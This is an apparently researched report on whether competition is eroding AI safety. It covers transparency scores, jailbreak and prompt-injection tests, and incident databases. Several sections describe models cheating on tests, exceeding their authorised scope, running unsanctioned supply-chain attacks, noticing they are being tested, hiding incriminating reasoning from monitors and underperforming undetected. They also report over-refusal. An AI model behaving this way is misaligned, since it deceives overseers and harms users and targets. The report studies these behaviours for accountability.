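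In October 2024 it also disbanded its AGI Readiness group, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded a small team called Mission Alignment and reassigned its members.

The effects of a team's closure are hard to determine, even when its date is easy to find. The researchers may continue the same work in another department, but without a manager who could argue for their share of the computing power or object to a release. To assess the effects, an observer would need to know what the researchers worked on before and after the move, which a list of closed teams doesn't include.

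The closest thing to a headcount is an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2024 he estimated that nearly half of the roughly thirty people at the company who worked on the long-term risks of AI had left. The figure depends on his memory and on his view of who counted as a safety researcher. It leaves out people who worked on everyday misuse, such as those who build filters against harmful requests. It also counts departures but not new hires. If fourteen of the thirty left and the company then hired twenty, the group would have grown to thirty-six, though with less experience.

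Departures can still be informative when people explain them. According to Windows Central, Leike said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about safety and that the company had put products ahead of it. He had led one of the teams concerned, so he knew what it had requested and received. People who resign in protest have some reason to describe their former employer harshly, but Leike's complaint about computing power was specific, and OpenAI could have answered it by publishing the figures. His statement is better evidence about OpenAI in 2024 than a count of resignations would be. It doesn't show whether staff at other developers had fewer complaints or were only quieter about them.

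### Late and missing documents

Anyone can check whether and when a company published a system card. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was very late in publishing the model card (its name for a similar document) and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced). xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

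Google and xAI published their cards late, while OpenAI decided that its usual practice didn't apply. That may have been reasonable for a model that could do little more than its predecessors. But a company that decides for itself which models are frontier models can publish less documentation by narrowing the definition. Anyone tracking missing cards should therefore count every major release and record the company's reason separately.

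Whether a model card is late also depends on what counts as a release. Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" version, and a company could argue that a card is due only when the finished product appears. But users can misuse an experimental version as soon as they have access to it, so it seems better to measure the delay from the date of first public access.

A model card may come out after the model because testing ran late, or only because the document took longer to finish, for example if lawyers spent three weeks editing it. Either delay deprives users of information, but users also lose protection if the model was released before testing ended. If the card dated each test and named the version tested, readers could tell which had happened. Without those details, a delay is weak evidence of rushed testing, though repeated delays by the same developer give outsiders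 more reason to suspect it.

Four cases are also too few to establish a trend. A better measure would be the share of each developer's major releases that had a card on the day of release, counted the same way every year. Published safety commitments are also a form of documentation, and the Future of Life Institute's assessors concluded in July 2026 that four leading companies had weakened theirs, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

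### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures documentation more systematically. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT.) Researchers from Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, giving a point for each one on which the company discloses enough. The indicators cover the resources behind the company's leading model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Two researchers score each indicator separately, and in all three editions they agreed at least 85% of the time before settling their differences.

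The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. (The researchers give the last figure as 40 in some places and 41 in others.) Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) presented the 2025 drop as a decline in disclosure. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, gave the same figures but cautioned that the criteria had changed. The same caution applies to the 2024 rise.

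For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched the internet for what each company had already published. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts that had never been public. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which added 14.2 points to the mean score. Without it, the mean would have been about 44, so the new disclosures account for roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise from 2023.

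The public learned more, so transparency did improve, but a company could raise its score without changing how it built or tested its model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, entered the same model, Jurassic-2, in both years, and its score rose from 25 to 75. The company wrote its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the scoring.

The 2023 average was probably also too low. In 2025, the researchers again searched for information on companies that submitted no report, and they had an AI agent do the same search. The agent found relevant material they had missed on about 13 indicators per company. Not all of it would have earned a point, but their 2023 search presumably had similar gaps.

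The 2025 edition changed more, with only nine indicators left the same, 36 adapted and 55 new. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers wrote the other six. Four companies entered the index for the first time, and five that had taken part in 2024 were no longer in it.

Nine companies received scores in both years. The table also gives their 2023 scores where they have one. (The 2025 paper contains two different scores for Anthropic and two for Meta. The ones here reproduce its published average.)

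| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |

The average for these nine companies fell from 55.3 to 49.2, a drop of about six points. The published average fell by 17 points, and the other eleven came from the change in which companies were scored. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

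The size of the drop also depends on which of the nine one looks at.

| Companies compared | Average, 2024 | Average, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored in each year | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 49.6 | 38.4 | −11.2 |

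Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Leaving them out reduces the drop to about two points, mainly because Mistral's drop was the largest. Part of that drop reflected a real loss of openness, because Mistral released the weights of its 2024 model (the numbers needed to run it) but not those of its 2025 model. But companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as those that didn't, partly because they could disclose facts that no search would find. They may also have been more open to begin with. On six indicators that outsiders could check without a company's help, they still scored higher, with 4.6 points to 3.5, but the gap was much smaller than in total scores.

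The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to the question of a race, because it leaves out the smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses. All five large developers in that row scored lower in 2025, and the scores of IBM and Writer no longer obscure the decline. However, Meta accounts for more than half of the combined decline. From 2023 to 2025, the average for the six companies with scores in every edition rose from 35.8 to 43.0, although Meta and OpenAI ended well below their 2023 scores.

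The change in indicators is harder to correct for. The researchers deliberately made some of them stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to earn. A company could now get credit for explaining that a supplier held the information, and several indicators covered only the five largest sources of data. The stricter standards may well explain a drop of two or even six points. They explain Meta's 29-point drop less convincingly, since IBM gained 31 points under the same rules. Scoring the 2024 reports again under the 2025 indicators would largely settle how much the change affected the scores.

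Individual disclosures give firmer evidence of decline. In 2024, the researchers credited OpenAI with a detailed account of how it enforces its usage policies. The account came from the GPT-4 system card and described human reviewers, automatic detection, warnings, suspensions and bans. The passage they found in the o3 system card says only that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may break the rules. OpenAI wrote its own report for the 2025 index, so it had the chance to point them to a fuller account elsewhere. Meta listed the categories of risk it considered for Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4.

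Many of the other losses have little to do with safety. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Companies have commercial reasons to hide such facts. Google, for example, told the researchers that figures on computing power could give competitors an idea of its methods. Competition may therefore be making developers more secretive without making them less careful, so a falling transparency score is not enough to show that they are less careful.

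The total score is also a poor guide to how well a company documents safety. Ten of the 100 indicators concern the model's risks and measures to reduce them. OpenAI and Anthropic each meet seven of these, Google three, Meta one and xAI none. The company Writer meets four, although its total of 72 is more than twice OpenAI's. Anyone interested in safety should track those ten indicators, and the ones on monitoring after release, separately from the total.

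Participation may itself be a useful measure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the share of companies submitting reports when asked fell from 74% in 2024 (14 of 19) to 30% in 2025 (7 of 23). The longer list of companies explains some of this, but Microsoft declined and Stability AI didn't reply, though both had taken part the year before. A company may have harmless reasons for not taking part, and one told the researchers that its team was too busy. Writing 100 answers takes staff time, and a company under pressure to release its next model might well cut that work before it cut any testing.

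### How early and how complete these records are

Process records can appear while there is still time to act on them. The Financial Times published its story before OpenAI released o3, so customers and officials could have asked for longer testing before the release. Anyone can see that a system card is missing on the day a model is released. The transparency index is much slower. Its researchers began designing the 2025 indicators in January of that year, chose each company's leading model as of May and published in December, after OpenAI had replaced o3 with GPT-5.

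Outsiders see a developer's testing plans and internal messages only when someone discloses them. Most of the evidence on testing and staffing concerns OpenAI. This may be because its practices are worse than its rivals', or because more of its former employees are willing to talk and more journalists ask about it. If a developer's staff all kept quiet, outsiders would have almost no evidence of a decline there.

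None of these measures can establish how good the testing was, and even a full and accurate system card may describe poor tests. To judge the tests, an observer would need to know what they missed, which becomes clear only when someone else attacks the same model or users find the failures.

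## Jailbreak resistance and harmful output in tests of successive models

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. The tests include red-teaming developers' safeguards against misuse. The results give outsiders a measure of safety that doesn't depend on developers' accounts of their own testing.

### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

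A universal jailbreak is an attack that works across a wide range of malicious requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long an expert needed to find one for biological misuse requests on two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes on the earlier system, because it still had a publicly known weakness, and over seven hours on the later one, which required a new attack. The institute attributes the increase to extra layers of defence at several companies, including faster repair of known jailbreaks and programs that monitor conversations.

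The testers eventually broke both systems, as they have every other system they have tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards. The comparison therefore measures how much effort a jailbreak takes. Making jailbreaks harder is still useful, because a novice would probably need far longer than the institute's experts, and the delay gives defenders time to prepare.

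The 40-fold increase is an imprecise estimate. If each figure came from a single search, and an expert who is still searching is equally likely to succeed in any given minute, two equally strong systems would produce a gap this large in favour of the later one about 2% of the time. The later system was therefore probably stronger, but under these assumptions the 90% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 2 to 800. The institute also picked this pair to illustrate progress, and such examples tend to be more striking than average.

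The institute doesn't name the two systems, so readers can't tell whether the same developer made both. Some of the 40-fold gap may be a difference between developers, whose systems vary widely even among very recent releases. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some of these systems, while others took specialists many hours to break.

Protection also varies with the type of request. The UK AI Security Institute usually found models much easier to jailbreak for purposes other than biological misuse, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Developers build some monitoring programs for only one type of misuse, and they can block a topic more freely if few people have a harmless reason to ask about it. The institute's shorter summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, limits the claim of progress to "certain models and categories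 of harmful requests".

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are especially hard to protect. A user can easily remove the model's tendency to refuse and switch off any separate monitoring, and the developer can't fix copies that other people hold. The institute's experts got past the safeguards on these models about as quickly as they did on the less well-defended closed models.

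With so much variation, an industry average can mislead. Suppose that jailbreaking three developers' models takes ten minutes, one hour and seven hours. If the developer with the best-protected model raises its time to 20 hours, the average rises from 2.7 hours to 7.1. An attacker who can choose among the models still needs only ten minutes, as long as the least protected one is capable enough for the purpose. Anyone looking for a race to the bottom should therefore track the least protected model separately.

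### Does effort explain the differences?

The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable models are and how well they resist attacks. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, with the success rate of attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that a developer puts into building, testing and deploying them.

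If this is right, jailbreak results could partly stand in for effort that outsiders can't observe. However, the institute gives no measure of developers' effort to compare with its results. Readers have to rely on the judgement of testers who have worked with these companies, which is useful but hard to check. The low R² is evidence against capability as the explanation, but it leaves others open, such as better tools. The institute also says that companies choose which models get their most advanced safeguards, so a hard-working developer may still release a poorly protected model.

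### Jailbreak tests in 2026

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such methods make it harder to compare the hours experts need to jailbreak successive models, because the hours can fall even when nobody has weakened the safeguards. Testers could correct for this by attacking each new model with both their old and new tools.

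Later that year, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours' work, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. Six hours may have been an improvement for cyber requests, even though it is slightly less than the seven hours reported in 2025, because the earlier figure concerned biological misuse, which developers defend most heavily.

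OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more intensive safeguard testing than for any earlier OpenAI release. The company used over 700,000 hours of A100 chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Yet according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites the system card, the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours.

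OpenAI replied that it had reproduced and fixed the attacks that the institute reported. It also argues that an attacker has to complete several steps before causing severe harm, and that it has safeguards at each one. The institute expected further testing to uncover similar attacks. Fixing reported jailbreaks makes a model safer, but the number that remain is still unknown. If experts succeed in every test, the results don't show whether a developer has fixed most weaknesses or only a few. Hours per jailbreak would help show the difference, if the institute published that figure for every model.

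### Misbehaviour that nobody requested

Other tests measure how models behave without a malicious user. In July 2026 the institute published results from cyber tests in which a model must find a hidden piece of text inside a simulated computer system. All five models tried to cheat, for example by taking prohibited actions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The rate was 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and its Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If each model had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the three OpenAI models show no clear trend.

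In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no instances of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to engage with the research. Refusing is different from sabotage, but it leaves testers with less evidence of how a model would behave if it took part.

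OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in two tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that it stays more reliably within the limits people set for it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also built a test based on an incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its authorised scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0.0%.

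In simulations, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. The rate was 29.2% for a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber filters switched off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*).

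Both results could be accurate. A developer that has just had a serious incident will try to prevent another, and its next model may learn to behave well in similar situations without becoming more restrained elsewhere. OpenAI later amended its system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to note that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The institute's result may also partly reflect Astra's greater skill. If the rate counts only completed attacks, a model that succeeds more often will score worse than its predecessor even if it attempts no more attacks. Counting attempts separately would show how much of the increase came from skill.

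Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates tests of this kind. One AI model plays the user and invents a situation, and another grades how the tested model behaved. In the first trial, of 14 models in 111 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best. The grader rates how serious the behaviour is, so a lower average could come from either rarer or milder misbehaviour. This ambiguity affects later Petri scores, which some people cite as evidence that competition has improved alignment. Scores from different versions of Petri are comparable only if someone regrades the old conversations with the new version.

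### One developer's scores over five models

OpenAI's system cards give more detail on harmful output over several generations of models. The company tests each new model on real conversations that earlier models handled badly. It runs these tests without the filters that protect the finished product and grades the answers against its own content policies. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, converted from the scores OpenAI published with GPT-5.6.

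| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Non-violent crime | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Extremism | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Hate | 19.2 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Self-harm | 7.4 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Gore | 20.0 | 12.3 | 16.9 | 20.0 | 29.2 |
| Sexual content | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
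| Sexual content involving minors | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Average without hate | 6.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The average, which excludes hate because that test changed, improved with GPT-5.2 and then worsened with GPT-5.5. OpenAI judged that the GPT-5.6 models performed similarly to their predecessors except on gore. It also noted that the test uses deliberately difficult cases, so the rates don't represent ordinary use. It forecast from a broader sample of ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.6 Sol would break the content rules about as often as GPT-5.5.

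Some of the samples are probably very small. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations beside these scores, but the extremism scores exactly match a test of 53 conversations, and the gore scores fit a test of 65. If those sizes are right, the rise in the extremism score from 0% to 7.5% was four bad answers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 12% of the time. Bad answers about gore would have risen from 13 with GPT-5.5 to 19 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could also be chance.

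A model's score can also change from one system card to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it published a self-harm score equivalent to 4.1% unsafe answers. The later card gives 8.3% for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI compares each new model with the latest versions of its older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 5.5%, so the figures published at each launch show a decline in safety on this test from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's later comparison shows an improvement.

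The hate scores are harder still to compare. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.5 an unsafe rate of 13.2%, and explained that the grader had marked it down for translating hateful text, which the company's policies allow. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged the hate test with a separate harassment test, and GPT-5.5's rate became 0.0%. But the combined figures for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical to the hate-only figures in the earlier card, where the same three models had unsafe rates of 19% to 29% on harassment. The apparent improvement from 5.7% to zero therefore seems to come from comparing two different tests.

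A developer has more reason to investigate a surprisingly bad score than a surprisingly good one, so its corrections will tend to make its models look safer, even if each correction is reasonable. An outside grader who checked a random sample of both safe and unsafe verdicts would avoid this bias.

### Tests that change along with the models

OpenAI has changed its jailbreak tests even more. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it adapted an academic test called StrongREJECT, which combines known jailbreaks with forbidden requests. For GPT-5.6, it used simulated attackers that adapt during a conversation, and counted a success only if the model withstood every attempt. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, but called these results "directional rather than definitive" and expected the comparison to change as it improved the test.

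OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card also describes a fixed set of prompts that attacker programs wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Such a set exaggerates progress. Suppose two models are equally robust and each fails against a random 10% of possible attacks. A test made up only of attacks that beat the older model would score it at 0% and the newer one at 90%.

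OpenAI acknowledges that older models can be expected to score low on this test. As a check, it took half of the prompts from an attacker program that it hadn't used to train Astra. Astra also did better than earlier models in a separate test against adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. Astra is therefore probably more robust than its predecessors, but the fixed test can't measure by how much. A new set of attacks, developed without reference to any one model, would give a fairer comparison.

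The evidence of progress is clearer for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page to redirect an AI agent. OpenAI ran the same tests on several models. In a test of search and calls to other software, resistance rose from 42% for GPT-5.1 to 57% for GPT-5.2, 70% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of services connected to the model, it rose from 65% to 100%. These changes are too large to be noise and suggest that OpenAI has become much better at stopping known attacks.

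OpenAI dropped both tests from the Astra card because recent models score close to the maximum. The replacement test uses GPT-Red, an AI model that searches for new attacks. Resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. However, OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra may be less resistant to other attackers. Tests that OpenAI commissioned from Gray Swan, an outside company, reduce this problem.

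Retiring a test that has become too easy makes sense, but outsiders can then no longer tell if a later model has become vulnerable to the old attacks again. OpenAI says it repeats old jailbreaks internally to check for this. Publishing one line of those results with each model would let outsiders keep comparing new models with old ones, with little effort from the company.

### Benchmarks shared between developers

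Standard benchmarks avoid some of these problems because they test models from many companies on the same questions. HELM Safety combines five tests covering social bias, dangerous requests, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and needless refusals. AI models grade the open-ended answers. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. The average in its chart rose from about 0.87 for 2024 models to 0.93 for 2025 models, but the best score was 0.98 in both years.

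The weaker models have therefore been catching up, while HELM Safety can no longer show whether the best ones are improving. Its average could also hide a decline, because a model that lost ten points on one of the five tests would drop only two points overall, which is about the gap between many neighbouring models. Examining the five scores separately is a better way to look for falling standards.

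AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, tests models with and without jailbreak attempts. It covers 12 types of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation, and gives grades from "poor" to "excellent". Most models scored "good" or "very good" on ordinary prompts, but nearly every model's score fell under jailbreak attempts, some by a full grade or more. A good score on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a determined attacker. The jailbreak version is still a trial, and MLCommons identifies the models only by number, so outsiders can't use it to track a particular developer's models over time.

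Most developers don't report results on common safety benchmarks. Stanford HAI looked at seven leading models and found that developers reported scores on the same capability tests for nearly all of them. For nine tests of safety and related qualities, most results were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of these tests, and only GPT-5.2 had one for StrongREJECT.

Stanford HAI notes in the companies' defence that they run many internal tests and that some qualities, such as fairness, depend heavily on context. Jailbreak resistance is easier to score uniformly, so context is a weaker excuse for not reporting it. The missing scores also make a decline in documentation more serious, because outsiders would need those scores to notice a decline in safety.

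### Refusing too much

A developer can improve many safety scores by making its model refuse more often. This prevents some misuse, but it also leaves legitimate questions from nurses, security researchers and novelists unanswered. One of HELM Safety's five tests penalises needless refusals, which limits how much a developer can raise its model's average score this way.

OpenAI's filters for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models. This could greatly improve safety or mostly block harmless requests. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. An old filter blocks 50 of them and 100 harmless requests, while a new one blocks 90 harmful requests and 1,410 harmless ones. The total blocked rises tenfold, from 150 to 1,500, but the number of harmful requests that get through falls only from 50 to 10. OpenAI acknowledges that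 its filters inconvenience legitimate users, and lets them retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

OpenAI reports that Astra gave safer answers to harmful requests than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and refused fewer harmless ones. Refusing more requests would not produce both improvements. But both rates come from OpenAI's own test, and its choice of "harmless" requests affects the results. Outsiders would learn more if every developer published both rates for the same set of requests.

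### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can make successive models look safer even if their behaviour in real use stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 8%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 60% of tests, the measured rate falls to 4%. The developer could then report that misbehaviour had halved, although users would be no better off.

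Some evidence suggests that models notice when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model that wrote down such an intention, but in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. In another exercise, described in the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, researchers placed an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

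Testers often look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this method may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra also succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to underperform without getting caught. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. But if OpenAI measured that lower rate partly with monitors that read the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less would also appear to misbehave less.

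Recognizing a test can also make a model seem more dangerous than it would be in real use. A model that correctly concludes it is in a simulation might attack a simulated target because nobody can come to harm. Building tests from real tasks, as OpenAI did with its coding simulation, should reduce errors in both directions, because the model has fewer clues that it is in a test.

### Safety scores that follow capability

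Some safety scores may rise from one generation to the next only because the models are more capable. Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared dozens of language models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. They warned that developers could present gains in capability as progress in safety. The correlation seems to conflict with the UK institute's finding that capability has almost no relationship with resistance to attacks.

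The two findings mostly concern different kinds of test. Scores on tests of truthfulness or ethics tend to rise as models improve in general, because a model needs knowledge to avoid repeating a common misconception and has to understand a moral dilemma to judge it sensibly. Resistance to jailbreaks depends more on specific training and on filters outside the model. A more capable model can be easier to attack if its developer doesn't strengthen the defences to match.

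In one comparison that Stanford HAI cites, Llama 2 7B had the best score of 11 models for avoiding toxic output, at 0.98, mainly because it was the most likely to refuse toxic prompts. Mistral 7B, a similarly small model, scored 0.39. General capability can't explain much of such a large gap between similar models, so the gap probably reflects what their developers chose to train them to do.

The range of models in a sample also affects the correlation. Suppose that capability and a safety score have a correlation of 0.8 across a wide range of models. If a second study covers only a quarter of that spread in capability, the same relationship would produce a correlation of about 0.32, or an R² of 0.10, which is almost exactly what the institute found. A low R² among leading models is therefore compatible with a strong relationship over a longer period, but doesn't prove that one exists. The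 institute's other evidence, such as the large differences between recent releases, suggests that defences matter more than capability for jailbreak resistance.

A safety score that rises with capability is a poor way to detect a race, because developers could cut their safety work and the score would still improve with each new model. A fairer measure would compare a model's safety score with the usual score for models of similar capability. If a new model scores 0.92 and similarly capable models usually score 0.95, its developer may be doing less for safety than others, even if its previous model scored only 0.90.

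## Incidents and misuse in real use

Public databases collect cases in which an AI system reportedly helped cause harm, and developers disclose some of the misuse they find on their services. The databases have grown quickly, but so have the use of AI and press interest in it.

### How the records come about

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules that the database's editors follow. An editor opens a record for a specific event, such as a scam with a cloned voice, in which an AI system played an important part in alleged harm or near harm. Editors usually ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They add later articles, lawsuits and official findings about the same event to the existing record, so a widely covered case still counts once. They normally leave out forecasts,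 general criticism and failures that stay inside a test, such as a red team's successful jailbreak.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the automatic monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly cause harm) and unrelated news. The OECD adopted this method in November 2024 and set out to relabel its older entries to match. Until it finishes, comparisons between data from before and after that date are unreliable.

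Stanford HAI reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a 55% rise. The OECD's monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

The hand-edited AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed it. By mid-November 2026 it had reached Incident 1828. The table shows the number of new records in each period, based on that figure and on the quarterly summaries in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) and Atherton (2026).

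| Period | New records | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | about 210 | about 60 |

Many of these records concern older events. Atherton lists the records added from May to July 2026, with event dates. Of the first 119 dated events, only 41 happened in those three months. Another 31 happened earlier in 2026, 37 in 2025 and ten before that. This batch therefore added at least 37 cases to the 2025 total, about a tenth of the 362 that Stanford HAI reported. The 2024 total has had a year longer to include late reports, so the delay by itself would make the 55% figure understate the rise.

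Editors' choices about where to search also affect the totals. Atherton noticed AI-generated videos about an election in Kosovo, then searched back through local news for earlier cases. The resulting cluster does not show that Kosovo has more of this material than its neighbours.

The two databases can record the same case months apart. On 2 September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that used voice-changing software. The monitor has an entry for that day, while the AI Incident Database listed the case among its newest records in mid-November. The scam began in 2022, so even the earlier record came four years after the first harm.

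### What the counts include

Most incidents reveal little about the developers of the most advanced models. Of the 148 records from May to July 2026, 64 concern scams, political influence operations or sexual imagery, mostly involving faked media. Another 18 concern robotaxis, delivery robots and other machines. Only 11 involve agents or cybersecurity, and 11 more involve chatbots linked to violence, self-harm or similar dangers. These 22 records (15% of the total) are probably the most relevant to those developers' safety, although some of the others also involve their models.

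The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the same database, lists deepfake video as the most common purpose of the systems involved. The tools used to make these videos may come from small companies or be software anyone can download. Deepfake scams could therefore increase even while every frontier developer was improving its safeguards.

Even in the relevant categories, short-term changes can be misleading. Records about agents and cybersecurity made up 11% of the batch Atherton described for February to April, and 7% of the next one. But the second batch closed before the editors had processed several agent cases from late July, including some of the most serious to date.

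OECD's automatic *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has different problems. The top of its list showed sixteen entries from the first half of September 2026. Eight were hazards, including a bank executive's warning about job cuts and an argument over whether AI might crash the price of Bitcoin. Five concerned frontier developers' models. Two of those five, dated a day apart, seem to come from the same announcement by Anthropic. Another combined an intrusion by OpenAI's agents with an unrelated copyright lawsuit.

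The OECD expects some double counting. Its system adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate entry. A story that stays in the news for a month could therefore count several times. The AI Incident Database mostly avoids double counting, though its editors may keep one record for a whole campaign and another for a notable event within it.

Both databases depend on what journalists choose to cover. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries and prominent companies to be overrepresented, and harm inside private organisations to be underrepresented. Journalists' attention also shifts between subjects. Of the 14 incident themes in OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, some took up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. A developer that becomes famous would probably have more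 incidents recorded even if its models behaved as before.

### Dividing by use

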